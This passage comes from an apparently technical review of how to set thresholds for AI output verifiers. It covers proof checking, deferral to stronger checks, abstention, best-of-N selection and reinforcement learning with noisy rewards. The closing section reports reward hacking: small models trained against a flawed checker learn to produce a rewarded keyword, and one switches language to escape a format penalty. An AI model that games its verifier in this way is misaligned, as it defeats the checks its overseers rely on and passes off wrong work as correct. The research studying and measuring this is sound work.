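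1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, and the model must not repair any mistakes. An optional check compares the rewrite with the original and sends back anything that has changed its meaning.
2. The model checks each module separately. It sees the premises and the conclusions of any other modules that the argument uses, and assumes that those conclusions are correct.
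3. A *calibrator*, which is another call to the model, receives all the reported errors and a description of how strict to be. It decides which errors count. An author about to publish might want to hear about every small gap, while someone looking for a fatal flaw would not.
4. The whole process runs several times, and the proof fails if any run finds an error.

One proof showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is a stronger claim. Separating the lemma from the rest of the proof put the two statements side by side, and the verifier caught the mistake.

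Barkallah and colleagues compared Pseudo-Formalization with a plain judge that reads the whole proof, using the same model for both. Their first benchmark, Hard2Verify, has 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, with a label for each step. After eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. When the task was only to decide whether a proof contained an error, Pseudo-Formalization had much better flag recall but not always better flag precision.

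The second benchmark contains 100 research papers whose authors later announced 109 errors. Pseudo-Formalization found more of these errors than the plain judge and raised fewer objections that matched no announced error. Roughly 40% of the errors were still missed by both methods after eight runs. Both methods also raised several unmatched objections per paper, though some of these may have been real errors that the authors never mentioned.

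The third benchmark has the most informative labels because expert referees described what was wrong with each proof. The proofs are AI-written and come from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. With GPT-5.5, one run of Pseudo-Formalization found 66% of the errors the referees identified, at a flag precision of 77%. A plain judge found 54% at 76%. Additional runs raised the first figure to 71% and barely changed the second.

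Higher recall at nearly equal precision is a real improvement, not just a change in strictness. But the benchmark has only 16 proofs and 24 errors, so the gap between 54% and 66% is about three errors. It also leaves out every proof on which the referees disagreed, which might be harder to judge. GPT-5.5 extracted the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which of the verifier's objections matched them.

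On Hard2Verify, removing the calibrator's judgment made results worse than the plain judge's, probably because the module checks raise many objections that do not apply to the original proof. Removing the check on the rewrite made results only slightly worse and saved about a quarter of the cost. Checking each original step separately, without rewriting the proof, took about 56 calls per solution to match the recall of a single call to the plain judge, so the method's benefit does not come simply from making more calls.

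Barkallah and colleagues moved between high precision and high recall by changing the number of runs. They did not measure the effect of giving the calibrator different strictness levels. A strictness setting is a sensible idea, but models respond unpredictably to strictness in prompts, so users should test it before relying on it.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Language models often judge more accurately when they reason before answering. However, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that reasoning can make a verifier worse for users who can accept very few false alarms.

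Chegini and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a text was safe and if an answer agreed with the documents it was supposed to rely on, both with and without reasoning. They used token probabilities as scores and set the threshold so that the verifier flagged at most 1% of safe texts or faithful answers. The table gives four of the results, averaged over several datasets.

| Model and task | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Flag recall with reasoning | Flag recall without |
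|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B trained for the task, safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Lynx-8B, unsupported answers | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B, unsupported answers | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| QwQ-32B, unsupported answers | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

The accuracy columns use the default threshold, and the recall columns use the 1% limit. The other models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5, K2-Think and DeepSeek-R1, and each had lower flag recall on average with reasoning.

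Suppose a service checks 10,000 texts, 100 of which are unsafe. At the 1% limit, the Llama verifier in the first row wrongly flags about 99 safe texts with or without reasoning. It catches 40 unsafe texts without reasoning but only 14 with it. At its default threshold, the reasoning version would catch about 77 but also flag around 1,500 safe texts. A user who mainly wants to avoid missing unsafe texts might accept that many false alarms.

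Reasoning pushed the scores toward 0 or 1, even when the model was wrong. In one case, the model's probability that a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When mistaken flags score as high as correct ones, a higher threshold removes both.

The effect varied between datasets. On questions about Covid, QwQ-32B's flag recall at the 1% limit was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better than choosing one. Across all the datasets of unsupported answers, the average raised QwQ-32B's flag recall to 58.0%, with an accuracy of 86.0%. In reasoning mode, a prompt that asked for 90% certainty before flagging a text also raised QwQ-32B's recall on one safety dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked worse than using token probabilities,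 and on several datasets it caught nothing at the 1% limit.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and apparently no one has published a repeat of the experiment with newer ones. The closest evidence comes from Vaugrante and Hagendorff, whose ten judges included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Reducing the reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither the judges' accuracy nor their balance of errors. But low effort still allows some reasoning, and the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, which cannot show what would happen under a 1% limit on false alarms. Until someone tests that, a developer who needs very few false alarms should measure flag recall at the intended limit with reasoning on and off, where the model allows it.

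## Sending uncertain cases to a stronger check

A verifier that can only accept or reject has to guess when it is uncertain. Many systems add a third option, *deferral*, which passes the output to a stronger and more expensive check, such as an expert, a full test run or a formal proof. The citation-checking cascade described earlier works this way. Deferral can lower both error rates at once, but the extra checks take money or time, so it makes sense only when a check costs less than the expected cost of guessing.

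### Two thresholds instead of one

Let *c* be the cost of the stronger check, and assume for now that the check is always right. For an output with probability *p* of being correct, accepting still has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, rejecting still has an expected cost of p × C_FR, and deferring costs *c*.

Deferring has a lower expected loss than rejecting when p > c / C_FR, and a lower expected loss than accepting when p < 1 − c / C_FA. The verifier should therefore reject when p is below c / C_FR, accept when p is above 1 − c / C_FA, and defer in between.

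Suppose a false acceptance costs 100, a false rejection costs 5 and a stronger check costs 1. The verifier should then reject outputs whose chance of being correct is below 0.20, accept those above 0.99 and send the rest to the stronger check. Without the stronger check, the single threshold would be 100/105, or about 0.95, so the verifier would reject an output with a 90% chance of being correct and accept one with a 97% chance. With the stronger check available, it sends both to that check.

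Each threshold depends on the harm from only one of the two types of error, so a team that cannot estimate the harm from a false acceptance can still work out which outputs to reject without the stronger check.

As checks become more expensive, the two thresholds move closer together. They meet when

c = C_FA × C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

which is 4.76 in the example. Above that cost, deferral is never worthwhile. The limit is the expected cost of guessing at the single threshold, where accepting and rejecting are equally bad. Guessing costs less for every other output.

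| Cost of a check | Reject below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 99% |
| 3 | 60% | 97% |
| 4.76 or more | 95.2% | 95.2% |

In the earlier example of code changes, C_FA was 6.9 hours and C_FR was 0.68 hours. An engineer's review is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than about 37 minutes. If it takes 15 minutes, the engineer should review changes with a 37% to 96% chance of being correct.

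### Chow's reject option

The idea comes from work on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 and worked out its consequences in a 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Chow's "reject" corresponds to deferral here, because the machine withholds its decision and sends the character for a rescan or manual inspection.

Chow gave every error the same cost, so the machine should decide only if its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − *t*, where *t* is the cost of a deferral divided by the cost of an error. With two possible answers, deferral is never worthwhile once *t* exceeds one half, which agrees with the formula above when C_FA and C_FR are equal.

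Chow also showed that *t* is the rate at which errors fall as deferrals rise. When *t* is 0.2, another 100 deferrals prevent about 20 errors. When *t* is 0.01, they prevent only one, so removing the last few errors takes many checks.

The verifier's probabilities only need to be accurate enough to put each output on the correct side of each threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the upper threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether an output's probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Getting the side right is hard, though, when the upper threshold is 0.99. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is unsuitable when the probabilities are only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class in that case. A verifier that accepts, rejects or defers already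 has two thresholds, and its developer can tune both on outputs with known answers, just as with a single threshold.

### Why calibration is not enough

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, apply this reasoning to language models. They call the cheap verifier "weak" and the expensive one "strong". They prove that if the weak verifier's scores are calibrated, a policy with two thresholds is optimal, whatever weights the user puts on the two error rates. The lowest total cost such a policy can achieve is

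V = E[ min{ 1, (λ₁/α₀)(1 − W), (λ₂/α₁)W } ]

*W* is the weak verifier's score, E is the average over all outputs, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the false acceptance and false rejection rates. α₀ and α₁ are the shares of wrong and correct outputs. The three terms in the braces are the costs of deferring, accepting and rejecting, measured in units of one strong check. Setting λ₁/α₀ to C_FA/c and λ₂/α₁ to C_FR/c gives the two thresholds derived above.

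Under this formula, a calibrated verifier can still be useless. Suppose 80% of outputs are correct and the verifier gives every output a score of 80%. It is perfectly calibrated, but with costs of 100, 5 and 1, that score falls between the thresholds, so the system defers every output, as it would without the weak verifier.

The next table describes another calibrated verifier for the same outputs.

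| Score | Share of outputs | Cheapest action | Expected cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 75% | Accept | 0.4 |
| 50% | 10% | Defer | 1 |
| 2% | 15% | Reject | 0.1 |

This verifier lowers the average cost from 1 to about 0.42, and only a tenth of outputs need a strong check. Its scores are often close to 0 or 1, a property Kiyani and colleagues call *sharpness*. They measure sharpness as the average distance of the scores from 0.5, so 0.05 and 0.95 count equally. With the costs used here, though, the verifier can reject an output that scores 0.05 but must send one that scores 0.95 to the strong check.

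### Adjusting the thresholds during use

Real scores are seldom well calibrated, and the mix of outputs changes. Kiyani and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that needs neither calibration nor a stable mix. The user sets a target for the false acceptance rate and another for the false rejection rate, and the algorithm adjusts the thresholds as outputs arrive:

1. The weak verifier scores the output.
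2. If the score is between the two thresholds, the strong verifier decides.
3. If the score is above the accept threshold, the system normally accepts the output without a strong check. If it is below the reject threshold, the system normally rejects it. In both cases, it sends a small random share to the strong verifier anyway.
4. When a strong check finds a wrong output, the accept threshold moves. It rises if the output scored above it and falls slightly otherwise.
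5. When a strong check finds a correct output, the reject threshold moves. It falls if the output scored below it and rises slightly otherwise.

The step sizes depend on the targets. With a 5% target for false acceptances, each step up is 19 times as large as a step down, so the steps balance when one wrong output in 20 scores above the accept threshold.

Without the random checks, the system would get no feedback on the outputs it accepts or rejects by itself. If the accept threshold were far too low, the system would accept almost everything, and its mistakes would never be found. When it checks only one in ten high-scoring outputs, each error it finds represents about ten errors, so the algorithm multiplies the step by ten.

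Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay below their targets plus a margin that shrinks over time. With a step size of 0.05, random checks on 10% of outputs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs and still 3 points after 100,000. A user who wants a firm guarantee early would need many more random checks.

### Results on maths problems and Sudoku

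The error rates in the experiments were much closer to the targets than the proof guarantees. On maths problems at three levels of difficulty, with both targets at 5%, the false acceptance rates were between 4.7% and 5.3% and the false rejection rates were between 4.3% and 4.7%. On small Sudoku puzzles, where the verifiers judged one move at a time, the rates were 5.4% and 5.3%. However, the step sizes and starting thresholds varied between runs, and a new user would not know in advance which values work well.

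The last column of the Sudoku results shows the share of proposed moves that the strong verifier had to check to meet each target.

| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle | Share of moves checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier only | 44.2% | 5.32 | 100% |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 55% |
| 3% | 42.7% | 2.14 | 41% |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 | 39% |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 24% |
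| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 | 14% |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 | 0% |

With a 5% target, the system gained about 80% of the benefit of checking every move, using 39% as many strong checks per puzzle. As the target gets stricter, each additional puzzle solved soon takes many more checks. Tightening the target from 10% to 5% takes about 26 more checks for each additional puzzle solved, while tightening it from 3% to 1% takes about 180.

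The reduction in strong checks was smaller on the hardest maths problems, where the weak verifier's scores were less sharp. The system solved 60% of these problems with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when the strong verifier judged every answer.

A verifier can be well calibrated without being useful. On the easiest problems, 92.2% of the answers were correct, and the weak verifier's *Brier score*, the average squared gap between its score and the truth, was 0.089. A verifier that gave every answer a score of 92.2% would have had a better Brier score, 0.072, but would not have helped choose which answers to check.

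These experiments used 2024 models, with GPT-4o-mini writing the solutions and a DeepSeek model scoring them. For maths, the strong verifier was GPT-4o with access to the correct answer, and for Sudoku it was a program with access to the solution. Few real systems have this advantage. The results therefore suggest when to use a nearly perfect check, but not how well the method works with an imperfect one.

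### Guaranteeing an error rate for judges that abstain

Other methods fix the thresholds before use and guarantee an error rate for the cases the judge decides. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does this for language models that judge answers to factual questions. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If the token probabilities for "True" and "False" are too close, it searches the web and judges again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains and leaves the case for a person.

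The method sets both thresholds with a sample of answers that already have correct labels. For each pair of thresholds, it counts how many verdicts the judge would give on the sample and how many would be wrong. It then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate that should hold with 95% confidence. It chooses the pair that gives the most verdicts among those whose limit is below the user's target. For a 5% target, the judge needs at least 59 verdicts if none are wrong, or 93 if one is.

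The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the sample, so a new task, generator or judge requires a new calibration. It also assumes that search results stay about as useful as they were during calibration. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches three months later, fewer than half of the pages were the same, yet the average error rates stayed below the targets.

The labels must also be correct. A small language model produced them by comparing answers with reference answers. When exact text matching was used instead, the share of Natural Questions cases that one judge could decide at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero.

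The proof also assumes that the thresholds were chosen in advance, but the method searches through many pairs and keeps the best, which favors pairs that did well by luck. Badshah and colleagues offer a stricter calculation that accounts for the search. With a 20% error target, it reduced the share of cases decided from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. They used the looser version for their main results because average error rates stayed within the targets. But an average over 100 random splits of the data can meet the target even when some splits exceed it, so a user who needs the formal guarantee should use the stricter version.

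The method treats wrongly accepting an answer and wrongly rejecting one as the same error, so it doesn't suit a user for whom one is much worse. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example from the MAPIE software library, sets a separate target for each kind of verdict. It requires at least 80% of "hallucinated" verdicts and 85% of "not hallucinated" verdicts to be right, and limits abstentions to 20%. In a test with simulated scores, the judge abstained on 8% of cases, and 87% of its "hallucinated" verdicts were right. With the thresholds that looked best on the sample, the judge never abstained, but only 81% of those verdicts were right, barely above the target.

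### When the stronger check makes mistakes

Suppose the stronger check has a false acceptance rate of a₂ and a false rejection rate of r₂ on the outputs it receives. Deferring then costs

c + (1 − p) × a₂ × C_FA + p × r₂ × C_FR

and comparing this with the costs of rejecting and accepting gives new thresholds:

reject below (c + a₂C_FA) / [(1 − r₂)C_FR + a₂C_FA]

accept above [(1 − a₂)C_FA − c] / [(1 − a₂)C_FA + r₂C_FR]

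The next table uses the original costs of 100, 5 and 1.

| False acceptance rate of stronger check | False rejection rate of stronger check | Reject below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 62% | 98.7% |
| 20% | 5% | 85% | 98.4% |

Even a 5% false acceptance rate in the stronger check triples the lower threshold, below which outputs are rejected outright. Rejecting an output that is probably wrong is unlikely to discard a correct one, while deferring it creates a chance that the stronger check will wrongly accept it.

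Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order an imperfect test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for this decision from the test's accuracy. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* states that a test makes sense only if its result could change the decision.

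The stronger check's error rates matter only on deferred outputs, which tend to be the hard ones. It might accept 5% of all wrong outputs but 20% of the wrong outputs that the first verifier defers. In that case, the bottom row of the table applies. Deferral also doesn't catch wrong outputs that the first verifier confidently accepts, because they never reach the stronger check unless the system also makes random checks.

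The two checks are especially likely to share mistakes when the same model performs both. With a 20% target on HotpotQA, the small model Qwen3-8B could decide 5% of cases by itself. Asking it whether its own verdict was right raised this only to 7%, but giving it search results raised it to 74%. Badshah and colleagues credit the new evidence, but the prompt seems to have mattered too, because the search prompt raised the share to 57% even without search results. Even with search results, the study's judges were wrong on 12% to 32% of cases before any abstentions.

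Badshah and colleagues calibrate on the final verdicts, which takes the second check's mistakes into account. The algorithm by Kiyani and colleagues instead treats every verdict from the strong verifier as true. If the strong verifier keeps accepting a certain kind of fault, the algorithm fits its thresholds to those mistakes, and the reported error rates do not include them.

### When there are too many cases to check

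The thresholds work only if someone can check every deferred output. If reviewers can handle only 100 outputs a day and the verifier defers 300, the backlog delays correct outputs, and hurried reviewers may make more mistakes. Raising *c* in the formulas until about 100 outputs a day fall between the thresholds is better than checking whichever outputs arrive first.

When accepting a wrong output costs 100 and rejecting a correct one costs 5, the threshold for accepting an output without a check is a 95.2% chance of being correct. Reviewers with limited time should start with outputs near that threshold, where deciding without a check has the highest expected cost. Rejecting an output with a 95% chance of being correct has an expected cost of 4.75, so a check that costs 1 saves 3.75. For an output with a 50% chance, rejection has an expected cost of 2.5, so the same check saves 1.5.

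A fixed limit on reviewers' time also conflicts with fixed error targets. The algorithm by Kiyani and colleagues holds error rates near their targets and lets the number of strong checks vary, so a change that makes the weak verifier's scores less decisive could suddenly send reviewers more cases than they can check. A team that cannot add reviewers has to accept higher error rates or find a weak verifier with more decisive scores.

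### Reporting coverage

A verifier that is allowed to abstain can achieve a low error rate by deciding only easy cases. Suppose it would be wrong on 1% of 600 easy outputs and 25% of 400 hard ones. Its error rate is 10.6% if it decides all of them and 1% if it abstains on the hard ones, even though its judgment is equally good in both cases.

*Coverage*, the share of cases that the verifier decides, shows the difference. The table gives the coverage that Badshah and colleagues measured when Qwen3-14B judged answers written by Qwen3-8B.

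| Dataset | 5% error target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 100% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 86% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 81% |

At the 5% target, the reported error rate on Natural Questions was 0%, but only because the judge decided almost no cases. All the judges were small models, and stronger ones would probably decide more cases.

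Coverage is just as important when the denominators of the error rates include deferred outputs. Kiyani and colleagues calculate the false acceptance rate by dividing the number of wrong outputs accepted without a strong check by the number of all wrong outputs, so a system that defers everything has a rate of zero. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a system accepts 100 outputs without a strong check, 10 of them wrong. Its false acceptance rate is 5%, but 10% of the outputs it accepted are wrong.

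A fair comparison of two verifiers compares their error rates at the same coverage, or plots the error rates at every level of coverage. If one verifier has a 3% error rate at 50% coverage and another has a 5% error rate at 90%, the second may well be better on the cases both decide.

Even when a developer reports coverage, an average error rate can hide a group of outputs on which the verifier does badly. A 5% false acceptance rate could be the average of 2% on nine tenths of the wrong outputs and 32% on the rest. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the average, because the thresholds depend only on the score, not on the kind of problem. If some kinds of output matter more than others, the developer should report coverage and both error rates separately for each kind.

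## When outputs are selected or trained against the verifier

Many AI systems generate several candidates for the same task and submit one that the verifier accepts, or use the verifier's verdicts as rewards to train the generator. In both cases, the verifier's errors affect which outputs people see, and the best setting can differ from the one that works best for checking a single output.

### Choosing from many candidates

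Suppose a system draws *N* candidates for a task and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Let *a* be the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted (in earlier formulas, *a* was the false acceptance rate), and let *s* be the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate, correct or not.

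The verifier rejects one candidate with probability 1 − s. If the candidates are independent, it rejects all of them with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, so the system has something to submit with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. A randomly chosen accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives the chance of submitting a correct answer:

S = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to several generators. As *N* grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1 and *S* approaches a/s, the acceptance precision. Extra candidates raise the chance that the verifier accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct.

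Suppose 10% of candidates are correct. A lenient verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, so *a* is 0.09 and *s* is 0.135. A strict verifier accepts 50% and 0.5%, so *a* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.0545.

| Candidates | Correct submission, lenient verifier | Correct submission, strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 34.4% | 22.4% |
| 10 | 51.0% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 63.0% | 61.8% |
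| 22 | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 86.2% |
| No limit | 66.7% | 91.7% |

The lenient verifier is better with one candidate, and the strict one becomes better at 22. Of 50 candidates, 5 are correct on average. The lenient verifier accepts 4.5 of these and 2.25 wrong ones, while the strict verifier accepts 2.5 correct ones and 0.2 wrong ones. Losing half of the correct candidates matters little when there are several to choose from. In the threshold formula, C_FR falls when the generator can try again, so the acceptance threshold should rise.

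A stricter verifier still requires more computation. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show that a system that keeps drawing candidates until the verifier accepts one needs 1/s candidates on average, where s is the share of candidates the verifier accepts. That is 7.4 with the lenient verifier and 18.3 with the strict one. The strict verifier therefore uses about 11 more candidates per task and solves 25 more tasks in every 100, which works out to about 44 extra candidates for each additional task solved. Those 44 candidates take little computation if each is a short answer, but perhaps not if each is an agent's full day of work.

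Youden's index is a poor guide to this choice. It is 0.85 for the lenient verifier and only 0.495 for the strict one. In the simplest case that Mukherjee and colleagues analyse, the chance of ending with a wrong answer is

(1 − q) × (1 − q × J / s)

where *q* is the share of candidates that are correct and *J* is Youden's index. A higher *J* helps, but so does a lower *s*, and the strict verifier accepts so few candidates that it wins despite its lower index.

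The argument for strictness also holds only if the verifier accepts some correct answers to every task. If it rejects every correct answer to a task, generating more candidates cannot help. Many of the checking programs in *VerifierBench* had this fault.

### The resampling ceiling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described the ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying again until their answers passed. They studied two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, using the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to establish which programs were correct.

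If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the programs the verifier accepts from a weak model, the weak model can't match its accuracy by resampling, however many samples it draws. Stroebl and colleagues found this to be true of some weaker models compared with GPT-4o. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong.

Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests accepted between 1.5% and 31% of wrong programs across 17 models, with the highest rate for GPT-4o. Both this and the previous finding can be true because a strong model's wrong programs are more often nearly right, but it writes fewer of them. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and a strong one 80%, and the tests accept every correct program. With false acceptance rates of 1.5% for the weak model and 31% for the strong one, acceptance precision is 88% and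 93%, respectively.

Generating a correct answer is often easier than picking it out. When Llama-3-8B made thousands of attempts at each of 128 maths problems, it produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems. Submitting its most common answer to each problem solved only about 43%.

### When a wrong submission does harm

The success formula counts a wrong submission as no worse than an empty one. Suppose instead that a correct submission earns 1 unit and a wrong one loses *k* units. If all tasks are equally hard, the ratio of correct to wrong submissions doesn't depend on the number of candidates. It is 2 to 1 for the lenient verifier in the example and about 11 to 1 for the strict one. More candidates always help if *k* is below that ratio, but the system should submit nothing if *k* is above it.

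Because real tasks differ in difficulty, a moderate number of attempts can be best. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a system's candidates are correct 50% of the time on easy tasks and 1% of the time on hard ones. The lenient verifier's acceptance precision is then 95% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. If *k* is 1, the average value per task is 0.19 units with one attempt, 0.34 with five and 0.12 with fifty. After five attempts, the verifier has accepted an answer on 96% of the easy tasks, so nearly all later attempts go to hard tasks, where most accepted answers are wrong.

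Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern when they drew up to 200 programs per HumanEval task from four models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. The models are old, and the best limit varied a lot between them when the penalty was low, but the effect should appear wherever tasks differ in difficulty and the verifier accepts some wrong answers.

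A system that tracks its attempts could raise its acceptance threshold as rejections accumulate. A long run of rejections suggests that the task is hard, so the base rate of faults among the next candidates is probably higher. The likelihood-ratio rule derived earlier then requires stronger evidence to accept an answer than it would for one that passes on the first attempt.

### What happened with real verifiers

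Iyengar tested the choice of threshold on 492 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, using recorded attempts by one AI agent. A language model estimated the probability that each proposed repair was correct. With a single attempt, submitting the repair unchecked solved 32.5% of the tasks. Submitting it only if its estimated probability passed 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. The best policy was no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. The worked example shows the same crossover, but it came much earlier in Iyengar's test.

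Keeping the threshold at 0.5 for every number of attempts solved an average of 2.6 percentage points fewer tasks than the best threshold in hindsight. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, fits the success formula to a labelled sample of tasks and picks a threshold for each number of attempts. On tasks outside the sample, it came within 0.33 points of the best choice. A simpler version that pooled the verifier's error rates across tasks fell 2.36 points short. This verifier was more lenient on easy repairs, and pooling the rates hid that difference.

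The system can also submit the highest-scoring candidate instead of using a threshold. For the software repairs, this beat every fixed threshold Iyengar tried when there were two or more attempts. With many candidates, its success rate approaches the precision among the highest-scoring candidates, rather than the average precision among all those above a threshold. Those top scores may be unreliable. On MATH-500, choosing the highest combined score from a set of verifiers gave 86% to 93% correct answers, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. But on the science questions in GPQA, it gave only about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

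When the system submits a random accepted candidate, it can save computation by stopping at the first acceptance, since later candidates cannot improve the average result. In Iyengar's simulations of programming contests, stopping early gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved tasks raised success by about half a point.

### How random errors affect training

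In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts many problems, a verifier marks each attempt, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on anything else about the answer or the question. Let *f* be the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − r, and a wrong attempt earns it with probability *f*. The average gap between them is

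(1 − r) − f = 1 − f − r

Subtracting the group average removes any reward that correct and wrong attempts both receive, so the model can learn which attempts were better only from the gap between the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers. This gap is Youden's index, *J*, which is 1 for a perfect verifier. It is 0.3 for a verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, and also for one that accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones.

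*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that random verifier errors slow GRPO but still let it reach the same final accuracy as long as *J* is positive. At a *J* of 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, training makes the model worse.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping verdicts from a set of unit tests. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on its first attempt. The table gives the results after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

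| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | *J* | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow *J* closely, except that the two runs with a *J* of 0.3 produced different gains. The model improved by 3.2 points over its starting level when the verifier's only errors were false rejections, and by 1.8 points when they were false acceptances.

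GRPO's other step, dividing rewards by their standard deviation within the group, may explain the difference. At the start, about 13% of attempts were correct. False rejections affected only those attempts, so nearly all rewards were zero and the standard deviation was about 0.19. False acceptances rewarded many of the wrong attempts, and the standard deviation was about 0.44. Dividing 0.3 by each standard deviation gives a signal of 1.6 with false rejections and 0.7 with false acceptances. Rad and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how fast errors disappear late in training, but that part of their theory predicts faster learning without false rejections, the opposite of what they measured.

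When a verifier's errors are random, false acceptances do more damage than false rejections on problems the model usually fails. This should reverse on problems the model usually solves, because most attempts are then correct and can be falsely rejected.

This evidence comes from one small model, and the training was too short to show whether the noisy runs would catch up. Other experiments suggest that *J* is only a rough guide. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which flipping the rewards for 40% of questions (a *J* of 0.2) only lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on MATH-500 from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though *J* was higher, at 0.4.

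If errors were random, the lenient verifier from the first example would be better for training, with a *J* of 0.85 against 0.495, whereas the strict one is better when the system can choose from 50 candidates. With the standard deviation included, the difference in training is small at first. When 10% of attempts are correct, the lenient verifier gives about 75% of a perfect verifier's signal and the strict one about 65%. Once half are correct, the figures are 85% and 57%.

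### Errors that a model can learn to produce

Real verifiers' errors are often *systematic*, meaning they depend on some feature of the answer or question. If a verifier accepts wrong answers that have a certain feature, training rewards that feature, and the model may produce it more and more often. The false acceptance rate then rises during training, so a rate measured beforehand can be far too low.

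Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using arithmetic problems, whose answers a program can always check. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker and trained two small models for 500 steps. The table shows the share of new problems each model then solved on its first attempt.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
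| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly rejects half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Randomly accepts half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain technical word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

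Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%. Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo's results were still noticeably lower at the end. Rejecting a common format also caused little lasting harm, because the models switched to another format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed Qwen, which learned to answer in Chinese.

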